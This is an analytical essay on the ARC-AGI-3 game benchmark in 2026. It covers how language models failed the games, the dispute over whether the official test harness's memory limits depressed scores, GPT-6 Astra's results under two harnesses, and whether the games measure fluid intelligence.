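It is also hard to tell from scores this small how a model played. In a six-level game, the tutorial is worth 1/21 of the total, or 4.8%. A model that completed every tutorial as efficiently as people, but no later levels, would therefore score 4.8%. If it completed every tutorial just before the cut-off, it would score only 0.19%. A score of 0.2% could thus mean that a model solved almost nothing or that it completed most of the tutorials very slowly, but in both cases it hardly ever got far into a game at a reasonable pace.

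### How the models failed

In May 2026 the foundation studied 160 replays of two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to find out why the models did so badly. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' written reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three patterns.

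The most common failure was to notice what an action did without seeing what it was for. In cd82, the player must turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its fourth move, Opus had identified that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour paint. It never connected the two actions, and scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 guessed that ls20 was Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. It then used its moves to test that guess. The models likened other games to Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

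Finally, a model could win a level without understanding why. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be won despite the error. The next one required the player to match shapes and push them into place, but Opus kept the same assumption, clicked on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

This analysis is the foundation's most direct evidence for its diagnosis, because it examines the reasoning behind the scores. The Breakout mistake fits the claim that models fall back on what they know when they should be working out new rules. But the evidence is still thin, because the foundation gives examples without reporting how often each pattern occurred. GPT-5.5 also did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so its examples come from separate runs with a different setup.

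There is also no comparison with people. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* claims that someone familiar with Breakout would almost never make GPT-5.5's mistake, but offers no data. People surely compare new games with old ones too, but they may drop a bad comparison sooner. The human replays record only moves, so they can't show whether this is true.

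In some of the failures, the models seem to have learned something and then lost track of it. In ar25, a game about mirror images, Opus understood the mirrored movement by its fourth move. On the second level it discovered, after 227 moves, that it could shift the mirror's axis, but it then began imagining rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also recognised the mirror effect but kept returning to other theories. A model that can't work out new rules should not get that far, but one that keeps losing its earlier reasoning might make these discoveries and then abandon them. OpenAI soon argued that the test software was making its models forget.

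## Did the test setup cause the ARC-AGI-3 gap?

Developers call the software around a model its harness. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness shows the model each new screen, keeps some record of the game so far and passes the model's chosen action to the game. It can also do more, such as letting the model write and run code. The foundation and outside developers disagreed from the start about how much help the harness should give.

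### The case for a bare harness

At launch, the foundation held that a general intelligence should not need help designed for a specific task. People at its test centre had no tools or strategy advice, and some still finished every level of a game. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore reserved official scores for models that nobody had specially prepared, all given the same short prompt. Otherwise, an engineer could put so much advice into a harness that the score would reflect the engineer's ability instead of the model's. To demonstrate this risk, the foundation released a program that beats every public game by replaying human moves.

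The foundation also cited an experiment it ran before launch. It had outside researchers build harnesses around three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on all 25 public games. A harness from a team at Duke University let the model use Python code to search the record of its own moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that success on the games a harness was built for does not carry over to new ones.

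The example does not support that conclusion well. tr87 was not one of the three games, so the 97.1% was a success on a new game. Most people who tried bp35 also failed to beat it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which collects results from outside developers, lists a Duke agent of the same kind at 50.2% on the public games in March 2026. The three games can add at most 12 points to that average over 25 games. If the foundation tested this version, most of the agent's score came from games the team had never seen.

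The foundation drew one sound conclusion from the experiment, that Opus 4.6 could read the screens and issue valid commands. Something else held it back on tr87, and poor access to its own history is an obvious candidate.

### What the models were forgetting

OpenAI made a similar argument in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The company found this odd because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed and had won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. In the replays, OpenAI saw the model think for a long time about each move but make little progress. The company blamed two features of the official harness.

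One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose a model in the ls20 maze steps on the switch, works out in its private reasoning that the switch changes the symbol the model is carrying, and replies "up". On the next turn, its input includes the earlier screens and the word "up", but not that reasoning. The model has to work out again what the switch does, and it may reach a different answer.

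The other was that the harness dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit leaves room for only about 42 screens. Opus 4.7 took 227 moves on the second level of ar25 to discover how to shift the mirror, and by then the harness would long since have dropped its first experiments.

OpenAI replaced both features with settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, and compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With both switched on, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth. This drop fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that retains its earlier reasoning does not have to repeat it.

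OpenAI ran this test and had an interest in the result. It also didn't report separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell which mattered more. But the model was the same in both runs, and neither setting contains any information about the games, so the test is strong evidence that the official harness lowered Sol's score.

The official harness did offer some memory. Its launch prompt told models that their entire visible reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could have recorded its discoveries there. ARC Prize later reworded the prompt to invite such notes explicitly, evidently because it thought the option was too easy to miss. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and expects the software to keep that reasoning, which may be why Sol wrote only brief notes.

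### Which kinds of help are fair?

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company offered to all its customers and had not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He recognised that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less even, but thought this tolerable if the foundation reported the settings and the cost.

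The article's headline comparison is unsound, however, because it sets Sol's 38.3% on the public games against 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the semi-private ones, and the two sets differ in difficulty. The foundation has contradicted itself about which is harder. In April it described the private games as much harder, but in its current testing policy it says the public games are harder than the semi-private set. Sol did better on the public games with the official harness, which fits the April description.

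Chollet's rule clearly permits retained reasoning and excludes a replay of human moves, but many systems fall somewhere between. In July, three outside agents, Tycho, Retrodict and baseline1, scored between 99% and 100% on the public games, according to their developers. Tycho and baseline1 have a model write a program that simulates the game and plan with it, while Retrodict makes the model check each proposed rule against everything it has already seen. These are sensible ways to learn any game, but the foundation discounts public scores because developers report their own results and can study the public games while building their agents.

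NVIDIA (2026) reported that Opus 5's score rose from 30% to 100% when the model ran inside NVIDIA's agent system, AVO. The 30% matches Opus 5's score on the semi-private games, but outside developers normally have access only to the public games, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

Memory and code tools don't guarantee a good score, either. In May the foundation adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness, to the games and gave it both. It scored 5.2% on the public set, about a tenth of the score reported for the Duke agent two months earlier. Evidently the design of the tools or the model using them also matters, which supports the foundation's worry that some harness scores mostly reflect good engineering.

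### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

By September 2026 the foundation was testing models in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and summarising long histories. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both, at six settings for how much the model reasons before acting:

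| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning Astra did before each move hardly affected its performance with the Provider Adapter, but had a large effect with the Standard harness. That effect was not simple, since Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. One possible explanation is that a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

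The bottom row also does not fully fit OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning off, Astra should have had little private reasoning to lose, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. The handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of that difference.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. News reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected the outlet's own coverage, noting that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

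Astra's notes, which compressed each game into a private shorthand, help to explain how it did so well with so little memory. In s5i5, a game about changing the lengths of coloured parts, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a three-step plan in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another game, it recorded the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced on one line. The foundation had seen other models use shorthand, but less precisely.

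Astra was also efficient in the sense the benchmark was built to measure. In the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had predicted the opposite. It now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as a person. If so, earlier models mainly struggled to understand the games at all.

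People were still far cheaper than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore met the efficiency condition in the foundation's definition of AGI when efficiency is measured in actions, but not when it is measured in money.

### Hidden ability or new ability?

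Later models repeated the pattern. These are semi-private scores, with the months in which the foundation listed them or the model came out:

| Date | Model | Standard or earlier official harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
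| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal reports the Standard scores for the last three models. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't list the harness. The table's figures for Argon and GPT-6.2 match their Provider Adapter scores, so the Fable figure is presumably a Provider Adapter score too.

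Scores with the basic harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about seven months. *Continual Harness* (sethkarten, 2026) noted that the best verified score was still 1.5% as late as 30 June. If the harness had only hidden an ability that the models already had, scores with it should have stayed low. The foundation changed the prompt before it tested Sol and Astra, so that change can't explain most of the later rise. The newer models must have become better at working out the games, keeping useful notes, or both.

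Changing the model also seems to have mattered more than changing the harness. Better memory raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points, while replacing Sol with Astra raised the score on the semi-private games by 55 points without that memory improvement. Sol scored only 38.3% even with OpenAI's preferred settings, so forgetting was not its only problem.

Still, the models of March 2026 were better than their official scores implied. Opus 4.6 could nearly master tr87 once it could search its history, and the Duke agent's 50.2% is slightly above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester on the same games. A model with no ability to work out new rules could not have done this, however well it could store and search its history. The result shows that "below 1%" was a bad measure of what the model could learn. It does not show that Opus 4.6 was already equal to the human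 testers, because the Duke harness also gave the model code to work with, which they didn't have.

The launch gap therefore had at least two causes. Models were worse than people at learning the games, and the harness made them look much worse than they were. Finding out exactly how much each cause contributed would require running the launch models on the semi-private games with the models' own memory features switched on.

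### Were the games too narrow?

Neither explanation settles whether the games measure fluid intelligence in general. They all use the same screen size and the same few actions, behave predictably, and have fixed goals. A system might become excellent at this kind of game without becoming much better at learning anything else.

The 2026 competition partly supports this worry. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on hidden games, using an agent that runs offline, without access to a leading commercial model. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the Standard harness, though on a different set of games. Competitors could design their agents for ARC-AGI-3, so the winning score may reflect skilled engineering more than general intelligence. The result also weakens the foundation's early claim that specially built harnesses fail on games their designers haven't seen.

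No competitor won the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for the first eligible agent to score 100%. Alexis Fox and the rest of the Duke team won the first prize for a paper, for letting a model search its complete history with code. At launch, the foundation had used their harness as an example of what not to count.

Success on one ARC benchmark also predicts surprisingly little about success on another. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Such a difference would be hard to explain if both tests measured one general ability. Poor memory settings may have lowered the model's ARC-AGI-3 score. The foundation can also answer that the ARC-AGI-3 games test exploration and goal-setting as well, but this would mean that a high score on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles was never good evidence of fluid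 intelligence in the broad sense.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. So a model can play ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly and still fall short of an employer's standard. This doesn't prove that the models lack fluid intelligence, because real work demands professional knowledge and judgement as well as quick learning.

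### Does memory belong to the intelligence being tested?

The foundation defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down. This is a real skill, since a player who learns a rule and then forgets it has not gained much. Astra's notes show that models differ in this skill.

But the human testers, who also had no notepad, kept their train of thought from one key press to the next. A person with severe amnesia might reason well and still fail these games, and we would not conclude that they couldn't work out new rules. Under its testing policy, the foundation aims to give people and machines the same procedure. Letting people keep their thoughts while removing the model's is a large departure from that.

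Memory is part of the ability being tested, which is a reason to leave a system's own memory switched on, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing how well models from different companies take notes, but a low score on it is weak evidence that a model cannot learn.

The foundation had partly anticipated this. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that commercial models would absorb the best general ideas from outside harnesses, as they had already done with step-by-step reasoning. Once a company sells memory as part of its model, it makes little sense to treat that memory as outside help.

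### The next gap

The foundation replied to Astra's score by pointing out that it had never promised that a saturated benchmark would prove AGI. According to TNW, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This matches what the foundation said at launch, and it is correct given how narrow the games are.

ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to test for invention, meaning creating new ideas rather than applying known ones. The foundation will have to define invention carefully. According to Faisal, the foundation's own account of 2026 said that AI had worked through open mathematical problems once people had stated them formally, and cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Many mathematicians would call such a proof an invention. The foundation seems to mean an earlier step, such as finding the question or the concepts needed to state it.

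The obvious objection is that the foundation redefines the gap each time models close it, which makes its claim very hard to refute. Any system short of AGI will be worse than people at something, so a determined test designer can always find another gap. The claim that models lacked fluid intelligence therefore has to be judged on the old tests.

The foundation's prediction about action efficiency was better in this respect because test results could disprove it, and Astra's did. ARC-AGI-4 would be more informative if the foundation made similar predictions before launch, said which results would count against them, and tested models from the first day with their own memory features switched on.
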